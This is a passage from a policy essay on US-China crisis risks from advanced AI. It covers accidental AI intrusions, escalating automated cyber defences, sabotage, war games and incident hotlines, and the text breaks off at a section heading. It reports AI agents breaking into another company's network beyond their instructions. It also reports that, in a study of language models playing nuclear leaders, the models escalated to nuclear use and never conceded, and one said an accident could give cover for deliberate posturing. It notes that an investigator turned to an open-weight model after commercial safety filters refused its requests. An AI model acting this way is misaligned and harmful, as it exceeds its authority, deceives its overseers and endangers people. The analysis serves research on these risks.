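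Identifying the model would not have shown who was behind the attack either. Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker had used a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. For its own investigation, Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests. An attacker in any country could have chosen the same model.

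The 2026 cases also made it easier for governments to pass off deliberate intrusions as accidents. Suppose a country discovers 100 AI intrusions into its sensitive networks, of which 10 are accidents and 90 are deliberate. If everyone responsible for an accident admits it, and a third of the deliberate attackers falsely claim theirs was an accident too, the country hears 40 such claims, of which only 10 are true. It would then have good reason to doubt every claim, including the true ones.

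Detailed evidence could make an honest claim more believable. But OpenAI published its full technical report, prepared with help from the security company CrowdStrike, on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation. A government might also stop a company from giving such evidence to a rival, because it would reveal what an unreleased model could do. The victim's best proof of who attacked might come from a spy or a hacked computer, and it would lose that source by showing the proof.

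Most such incidents would probably stay small, because governments tolerate a great deal of hacking. The United States has accused China of the intrusions known as the "Typhoon" campaigns, and China has accused the US National Security Agency of attacking its national time service since 2022. Neither responded with force. The danger of an AI break-in would therefore depend mainly on where and when it happened. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. An intrusion into a nuclear command network would be worse still. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was attacking, whereas OpenAI needed nine days to find out what its own agents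 had done.

### Automated defences that fight each other

The companies' response to these break-ins is to speed up their defences. OpenAI wants safeguards that operate as fast as AI agents do, and Hugging Face says that AI let it match its attacker's speed. This makes sense for a company, but if two armed forces did the same, they could start a fight that neither had chosen:

1. A faulty program or stray AI agent in the United States starts probing a Chinese military network.
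2. The network's defensive AI traces the activity to an American server and disables it.
3. American defensive AI detects an attack on the server, and disables the machines responsible along with others that look similar.
4. The Chinese system now detects a real American attack and disables more American machines.

If each reply takes ten seconds and a duty officer needs ten minutes to understand the first alert, the two systems exchange about 60 attacks before anyone tries to stop them.

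Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales and American share prices fell several percent within minutes before mostly recovering. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. A stock exchange can make all its traders pause, but nobody can impose a pause on two hostile armed forces.

It isn't clear how likely such an exchange is. Most automated defences only block an intruder or cut off an infected machine, which doesn't affect anyone else's network. The danger comes from software permitted to strike outside its own network, and little is public about how far either country allows this. Jiang notes that academics have a limited understanding of how much various countries' armed forces use AI.

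In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by somebody else, and the victim might be unable to tell the resulting attack from one the other government had ordered.

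Jiang proposes red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents, though the hotline would help only if both sides answered calls.

These proposals go further than the principle that Xi Jinping and then US president Joe Biden endorsed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI that attacked a rival's warning radars would not break that principle, but it could make the rival's leaders think a nuclear strike was coming. Neither government has publicly endorsed what Sisson and Jiang propose.

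Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. One government might think it requires an officer to approve every attack, while the other might think it only requires an officer to have once approved the rules the software follows. Even requiring approval for every attack might not achieve much. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders under time pressure may increasingly defer to a machine's judgement. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that a computer warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. He could do this because he had a few minutes and was willing to distrust the computer.

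Another difficulty is knowing which computers to leave alone. In his earlier paper, Jiang says that nuclear command networks may be widely distributed and contain many civilian or dual-use parts. He wants the two countries to look for ways to recognise these parts and avoid attacking them. But a government that told its rival where these parts were would also give it a list of targets. Defensive software might disable an ordinary-looking server without anyone knowing that nuclear forces depended on it.

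Some governments might prefer to automate anyway. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system intended to help launch a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders were dead. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Sabotage and retaliation

A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would know that it had started a confrontation. It might still misjudge how the rival would respond, because the two sides would measure the damage differently.

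Suppose one government corrupts another's training run to delay it by six weeks. The victim can't be sure it has found all the damage, so it believes it has lost 12 weeks and retaliates with sabotage that causes a 12-week delay. The first government, just as uncertain, believes it has lost 24 weeks and retaliates with a 24-week delay. Over three attacks, the delay has grown from six weeks to 24, and each government thinks its retaliation was proportionate.

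The victim might also have no suitable AI project to attack, or no way into one, and would then have to look for another target. In 2012 a wave of attacks disrupted the websites of major American banks. US officials blamed Iran and thought it was responding to sanctions and to cyberattacks such as Stuxnet, which had sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant. If they were right, Iran retaliated against ordinary companies. Neither Stuxnet nor the bank attacks led to war.

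Secrecy may have helped, since a government that keeps quiet about sabotage does not face a public demanding revenge. But secrecy can also mislead the victim about its own strength. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. It might then stand firm when it would otherwise have compromised, and panic when it discovered the breach.

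### How the conflict could widen

The same data centre can train an AI model, process payments for a bank and run software for an army. It may also share a power grid with the nearest city, so a saboteur who cut the power to delay a training run could also shut down a hospital. The target country would see damage to its economy and perhaps to its armed forces, and might conclude that a much larger attack had begun. Jiang adds that attacks on satellites or their ground stations could compromise nuclear command systems, so even a strike against communications could look like preparation for nuclear war.

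Alliances would bring in other countries. An attack on an American company's data centre in Japan, for example, would involve Japan as well as the United States. NATO's members declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their promise to defend each other, and in 2019 the United States and Japan said much the same about their own treaty. These declarations let the governments decide which cyberattacks are serious enough, which gives them room to hold back but makes their response hard for an attacker to predict. An American president who did nothing might worry, in line with Schelling's argument, that allies would doubt other American promises.

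A crisis over AI could spread to Taiwan even if the original dispute had nothing to do with the island. After an attack on an AI project's chips, many of the replacements would have to come from Taiwan. If China had carried out the attack, it would gain by interrupting those shipments, and the United States by protecting them, perhaps with warships. Beijing could see the warships as support for Taiwan's independence, and American commanders could mistake Chinese naval movements for the start of a blockade.

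The chip factories might also make both countries more careful. The factories depend on steady electricity, imported chemicals and foreign engineers, so a war could stop production even if no bomb hit them. This gives any country that buys their chips a reason to keep the peace. American export controls weaken that reason for China, which has less to lose from a shutdown because the factories can't sell it their best chips.

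Nuclear forces would make every step more dangerous. For example, an American approach called "left of launch" involves disabling an enemy's missiles before they fly, by cyberattack or electronic warfare. Jiang writes that it contributes to Chinese suspicion of US cyber operations. Chinese officers who found American malware in a shared network during an AI dispute might fear that it was meant to stop their missiles from launching. Even if they were wrong, they might feel pressure to use the missiles while they still could.

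The agreements that might have limited this danger have weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China was never a party to it. The United States, Russia and China are all upgrading their arsenals, and Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the upgrades include "more usable" weapons for regional wars.

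Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see an advantage in their country's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A government that will fire only after a nuclear attack, and is confident that enough of its weapons would survive one, can take time to find out whether a warning is real. But an intrusion into its command network could destroy that confidence.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 suggests how such a conflict might develop. Perry World House points out that it escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, although both countries have nuclear weapons. It also ended within days, which shows that nuclear powers can stop after a rapid escalation. But India and Pakistan knew who was bombing them, and in a crisis that began with malfunctioning software, governments might not know who was responsible.

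### Why both sides exaggerate and conceal

In a crisis, each government would judge the other partly by what its leaders and companies had been saying about AI for years. Much of this would be unreliable, because politicians exaggerate progress to look strong and win funding for new programmes. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Companies also exaggerate, to attract investors and resist regulation. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of OpenAI, which argued that rules on copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

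These people are mostly talking to Washington, but Chinese officials can also read what they say, and it isn't easy to tell a company's lobbying from a country's strategy. American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese companies that describe their products in the language of the latest five-year plan.

Companies and governments also have reasons to hide progress. Companies don't want competitors to copy their methods, and governments may fear that news of a breakthrough would invite sabotage or stricter export controls. A rival therefore hears bold claims about the future but has little evidence of what a project can do now. It may attack a harmless project if it believes the claims, or miss a dangerous one if it has learned to ignore them.

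Reassuring statements have a similar weakness. A government that wants only safe, commercial AI will make them, but so will one that is secretly trying to dominate the world. A rival that thought the two intentions equally likely before hearing such a statement should find them equally likely afterwards. A promise may still help two governments coordinate if each wants to hold back and needs only to know that the other does too.

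### Signals that a bluffer could not afford

A costly signal is more convincing because a liar loses more by sending it than an honest government does. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 20 to any government, because the rival will then leave its projects alone. An honest government would lose 10 in privacy and trade secrets by admitting inspectors to its data centres. A government with a secret project would lose 50, because the inspectors would probably find it. Only the honest government would admit them, so the rival can tell from this choice whether a government is hiding a project.

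If the inspectors were likely to pass on so many trade secrets that an honest government's loss rose to 25, that government would refuse inspection too. Its refusal would look like a sign of guilt, although it was only protecting its companies. This is a serious problem in AI because the evidence that would reassure a rival could often help the rival catch up.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the theory of costly signals to AI. A government can tie its own hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money up front on something that would be useful only if it meant what it said. It can also take on a burden that lasts for years, such as accounting for how its data centres use their AI chips.

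Each kind of signal has limits. A public promise is more convincing when voters or a legislature might punish the leader for breaking it, so American officials may doubt a promise from China's government, which controls its press. Chinese officials may doubt an American promise because the next president could cancel it. Continuing costs are more reassuring because a rival will notice if a government stops paying them. Leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage would be a very strong signal, but few governments would want to do this.

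Admitting an accident can be a costly signal too. When OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it risked lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company would be unlikely to accept those risks just to cover for its government. But the signal would be weaker if the government could promise to protect the company from the courts.

### When caution looks like hostility

Actions are often as ambiguous as words. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, American officials said they were protecting national security and targeting military uses. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused them of abusing export controls to preserve American technological dominance. That interpretation also had evidence behind it, since Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the country must keep "as large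 of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

China's drive to make its own chips could be misunderstood in a similar way. Beijing sees it as a sensible answer to the controls, but Washington could see it as preparation for a war over Taiwan, because a country that makes its own chips can better survive the loss of the island's factories. Beijing, in turn, could take new chip factories in the United States as a sign that Americans expect a war, or that they would no longer fight to defend Taiwan.

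Outsiders can misread a pause for safety because they cannot see why a project has stopped. After the July break-in, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and explained why. The explanation was believable because OpenAI admitted to a serious accident. If a Chinese company delayed training without explanation, American analysts might think that it was short of chips or had moved the work to a secret site. They might then urge American companies to hurry.

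Even a proposal for joint restraint can look like a trap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Although McGuire no longer speaks for the government, his remark fits China's warning, reported by AsiaOne, that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. More official talks might help each side explain itself, but Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that the two governments had held none on AI since May 2024.

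American cyber policy is the example most relevant to sabotage. Under its doctrine of "persistent engagement", US Cyber Command continuously confronts hostile hackers outside American networks, before they can do damage at home. It also sends "hunt forward" teams to look for malware on the networks of countries that invite them. American officials describe these operations as defensive, but Jiang reports that Chinese strategists have long feared the United States could use them for broader cyberattacks against China.

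Signs of a break-in can fit either spying or sabotage, because a hacker who can watch a network can often damage it too. If an American team broke into a Chinese AI company only to find out whether it was automating its research, the company's security staff would find much the same traces as if the team had come to wreck the project.

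## What have war games and simulations shown?

No government has yet faced a crisis over a rival's bid for superintelligence, so researchers have asked people, and more recently AI models, to act one out. A war game gives each player a role and a situation, and what happens next depends on their decisions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that arguments about AI destabilising crises have been little tested outside the literature. Games are the closest thing to a test so far, but their results can depend as much on the designers' assumptions as on the players.

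### Racing around a table

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

Usually 8 to 12 people split into four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two actions of any kind it can think of, decides which AI research to fund, and may keep its choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice, and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would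 change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, without giving a count, that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Their example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet, but some teams used military force, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Before the last turns, military force mattered mostly over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded to seize the island's chip factories, mainly for the computing power. Losing those chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

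The attackers' reasons fit the commitment problem. Without a treaty protecting their independence after the race, players saw the leader's deployment as a threat to their state's survival and felt justified in taking enormous risks to prevent it. This often happened even when the leader had worked hard on safety, because a safe AI that obeyed its owner still frightened everyone else. Other attacks came from fear of unsafe AI. The Chinese team sometimes resorted to force when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety.

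In the game, American elections take place every second turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other teams could no longer rely on existing agreements, though the effect varied with how participants played the new president.

Secrecy also made the games less stable. Build-ups of cyber power destabilized them more than build-ups of armed forces, perhaps because they were often hidden, unlike military build-ups. Late in a game, one side often led in AI while the other led in hacking and could steal its rival's AI work. Such thefts were among the most common events in the games and often surprised the victims.

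These games are better evidence that vulnerability alone does not restrain a race than that an announced threat would fail. Rivals could clearly reach each other's projects and the teams raced anyway, which is some evidence against MAIM. But the last of the games took place in July 2024, eight months before Hendrycks and his co-authors published their proposal, and a threat the teams didn't expect can't have deterred them.

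In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually cheated. The rules may have encouraged this, because the facilitator could ask each team in private whether it was complying or defecting, which would suggest cheating to players who hadn't thought of it. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

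Good endings nearly always required the two governments to cooperate. Pausing before the most advanced stage often helped too. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical. Although they live in Britain and the United States and favour Western values, they also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement was in place.

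### Who wrote the rules and who played

The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the study with one colleague. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of their conclusions rest partly on memory. They acknowledge these weaknesses.

Some findings also follow from the game's design. The game makes companies race ahead unless governments act early, which helps explain why governments spent most games catching up. To unsettle the players, the designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, but by 2024 the faster pace had turned out to be closer to what happened.

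The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The players' knowledge of the subject made their moves more realistic, but many found it easier to play Western leaders than Chinese ones. Chinese teams took safety at least as seriously as American teams did, though this may reflect the players' assumptions about China more than how its government would behave.

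### Advising an American president

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. The scenario most relevant to a race is Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times.

The exercise has two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the participants recommend a course of action to the president.

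Both pieces of news depended on technical claims that the participants had to judge. China might have been wrong about how fast it could move, and the American company had an obvious interest in sounding important. The participants wanted a government that could quickly work out whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage, because their advice depended on the answer. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous.

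The aggressive recommendations would also have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which are slow partly because they give people time to object. Officials would therefore have had less time to challenge a mistaken belief that a rival was about to win, when acting on that belief could do the most harm.

Participants also disagreed about the main danger. Those more afraid of falling behind China than of AI itself wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the size of the shared danger also determines this choice, but in the RAND exercise officials on the same side disagreed about how large that danger was.

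Participants who defined AGI differently disagreed about how much time the government had, and so gave it different advice. Two officials could argue about whether to risk a confrontation without noticing that they were using different definitions.

Two Moonshots exposes these confusions much better than it shows how a crisis would unfold. The participants advised only one government, and the scenario fixed China's decision in advance, so no Chinese player could respond to an aggressive recommendation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a second scenario, in which participants also acted as the principals of the US National Security Council. Rich Girven, who has written about the series for RAND, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

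### Language models as national leaders

Language models can play far more war games than officials have time for, and armed forces are already exploring how the models might help them make decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

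On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of causing an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up that scale. Only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was accidental.

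In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time in response to nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Payne describes the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

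Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. In some scenarios the crisis could last up to 40 turns, while in others players were told it would end by a particular turn. The table excludes games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

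Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents came to treat coercing it as safe. With a deadline, its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening an all-out nuclear strike. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out strike and won.

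All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of accidents. In one of the accidental cases, Gemini expected a nuclear threat, which was fairly close to GPT-5.2's actual choice of a "final nuclear warning", but an accident turned that warning into a full-scale attack.

The models could also exploit the accidents. Claude wrote that its accidental escalation "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government might also be tempted to exploit an accident. If a malfunction made it look tougher than it was, it would lose that reputation in the middle of a crisis by admitting the accident.

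### How much of this came from the rules?

The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn this. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Payne calls the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training or a concern for reputation might explain it. The scoring is a simpler explanation, because a side that made concessions while its opponent did not could expect to lose territory.

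The effect of deadlines is also less certain than the table suggests. The scenarios with deadlines differed from the rest in other ways. One was a fight for a regime's survival, and another was a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Payne acknowledges that these differences make it impossible to isolate the effect of time. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested and may behave differently.

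Some evidence suggests that Payne's rules are not the only cause of the aggression. He cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' behavior.

For leaders who take advice from AI, this sensitivity to framing is probably a bigger problem than aggression. A government that tested GPT-5.2 on crises without deadlines would have found it cautious, perhaps too cautious. But a crisis over superintelligence would almost certainly come with a deadline, because the argument for attacking is that it will soon be too late. An official who described the situation as a last chance could change the model's advice without meaning to. A sensible precaution would be to ask the same question with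 and without the deadline, and again from the rival's point of view.

The choice of model could also matter. When Claude played itself in a struggle between a rising and a declining power, the two sides had used nuclear weapons by turn four, and the game was over by turn seven. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, 40 turns passed without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games with different scenarios, so they don't prove that one model is safer, but they do give a government reason to consult more than one. The models in Payne's study also made the decisions themselves, whereas a leader with time to think can reject an adviser's recommendation.

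### What games can establish

Players in a war game can find a route to war that nobody had taken seriously. In Intelligence Rising, they showed why even a careful, safety-minded leader might have reason to fear its rivals. Their reasoning would be worth examining even if it had appeared in only one game.

How often players attack is much weaker evidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that even among war games billed as analytic, most lack enough control games or a proper measure of statistical significance. Small samples are a particular problem when war is unlikely but would be disastrous. If the true chance of war in a certain kind of crisis were 2 percent, six exercises would produce no war 89 percent of the time, and 43 games would produce none 42 percent of the time.

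More games would help with this. A two-player game, such as RAND's Breakwater from April 2026, needs fewer people than a simulated cabinet, and language models could play thousands of rounds. But more rounds would only show more precisely how those players behave under those rules. If the rules reward escalation, or if all the volunteers already believe that superintelligence would be decisive, additional games will repeat the same bias.

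The lack of real stakes could distort the results in either direction. Players face no real consequences for a reckless last move. Payne thinks that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and neither a language model nor a volunteer at a conference feels such fear. But fear can also make leaders rush, and a real president would be tired, badly informed and worried about looking weak at home. A game without those pressures might make a crisis look easier to manage than it would be.

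Comparing two versions of a game is more reliable than counting how often an outcome occurs overall. Researchers could run 20 games in which a treaty guarantees the loser's independence and 20 without a treaty, keep everything else the same, and assign players to the two versions at random. If the side that was behind attacked in 12 of the games without the treaty but only 4 of the games with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to luck. It would be good evidence that the guarantee had reassured those players, though governments might find such a guarantee harder to believe.

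## What can a hotline between Washington and Beijing do?

If an American AI agent turned up in a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing could use a hotline to seek a quick answer from Washington about whether anyone had sent it. A hotline needs equipment that both governments maintain, people on duty at each end, and some agreement about when to use it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have said very little publicly about how it will work.

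### What a message can achieve

A government can use a hotline to report an accident, deny responsibility, ask for time or warn the other side against a particular act. A dishonest government could also benefit from sending any of these messages, so the listener has to consider what kind of government would be likely to send the one it received.

A report of an accident is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion. In the earlier example of 100 AI intrusions, only a quarter of the claims of accident were true. Suppose governments report five of the 10 real accidents before the victim discovers them. Only one deliberate attacker falsely reports an accident that early, because a warning would send the victim's security staff looking for the intruder. Five of the six early reports would then be true.

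Denials are much weaker evidence, because innocent and guilty governments both make them. They can also be honest but wrong, as an American denial would have been in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. It would be safer to reply that no government agency is known to be involved, that officials are asking the AI companies, and that another message will follow by a stated hour.

A request for time is hard to grant, because an attacker would also want a few hours without a response. The sender can make it easier to grant by giving something up during the wait, such as by disconnecting the suspect servers. A warning over a private line may be less credible than the same warning in a speech, because the leader who gives it could back down without public embarrassment. However, privacy also lets the rival comply without losing face.

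### How the Cold War channels worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's long letters. Washington and Moscow opened a direct line on 30 August 1963. They chose teleprinters over telephones. Written messages gave leaders time to think before replying and reduced the harm that an interpreter's mistake or an angry voice could do.

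The line had its first serious test in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention against Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet forces could check Johnson's account by watching the aircraft. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American ships closer to the Syrian coast.

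In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because the duty to report didn't depend on first knowing who was to blame.

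The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 was a response to years of harassment between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. In May 1967, Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns at the other side's ships. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss them. Dangerous encounters became less common, partly because the people handling complaints were sailors, who understood what had happened and could discuss it in private. But the agreement couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

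The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, exchange routine messages such as notices of missile tests. Their staff work around the clock and use an agreed message format, so a message sent in a tense week goes to people who handled a similar one the week before. The two sides have kept exchanging messages even when relations were very bad. In November 2024, Russia used the system to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

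In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the use of the centres to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this arrangement in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow continued to deny interfering, and the channel could not establish the facts or make Russia accept them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) described the results as "modest".

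According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific risks.

Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that in August 2024 the governments agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI and to arrange video calls between regional military commanders. The commanders spoke the next month, but the second round did not take place under Biden. In November Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their statement included no procedure for checking this.

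Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately accept it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. At least for that round, trade negotiators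 had taken over the subject from security officials and diplomats.

Both governments announced the channel after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The table uses their wording as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
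| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But a company whose simple trading program malfunctioned might later cite the American term to argue that it had nothing to report, because the program was not superintelligent.

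The word "incident" is vague in both languages. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* ("China and the US reach eight points of consensus, agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents", 2026) uses *shijian*, which can mean any event, deliberate or not. Chinese has a separate word for an accident, *shigu*. Either government could therefore use the channel to allege a deliberate attack as well as to report a malfunction. This breadth is useful because the victim often won't know at first whether it is dealing with an attack or a malfunction.

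The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work could matter as much as the AI channel if the first sign of a runaway agent appeared in a military network.

Bessent gave a fuller account of the American aims in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement didn't mention testing.

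Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The account does not mention military decisions or the incident channel.

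Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not. A general who approved a campaign and left the rest to software would arguably satisfy the last one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

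The incident channel was just as unclear. When the governments announced it, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public documents still did not specify who would staff it, what threshold would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. Trump and Xi could settle these questions at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, though tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce have also been left for that meeting.

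### Why nobody might answer

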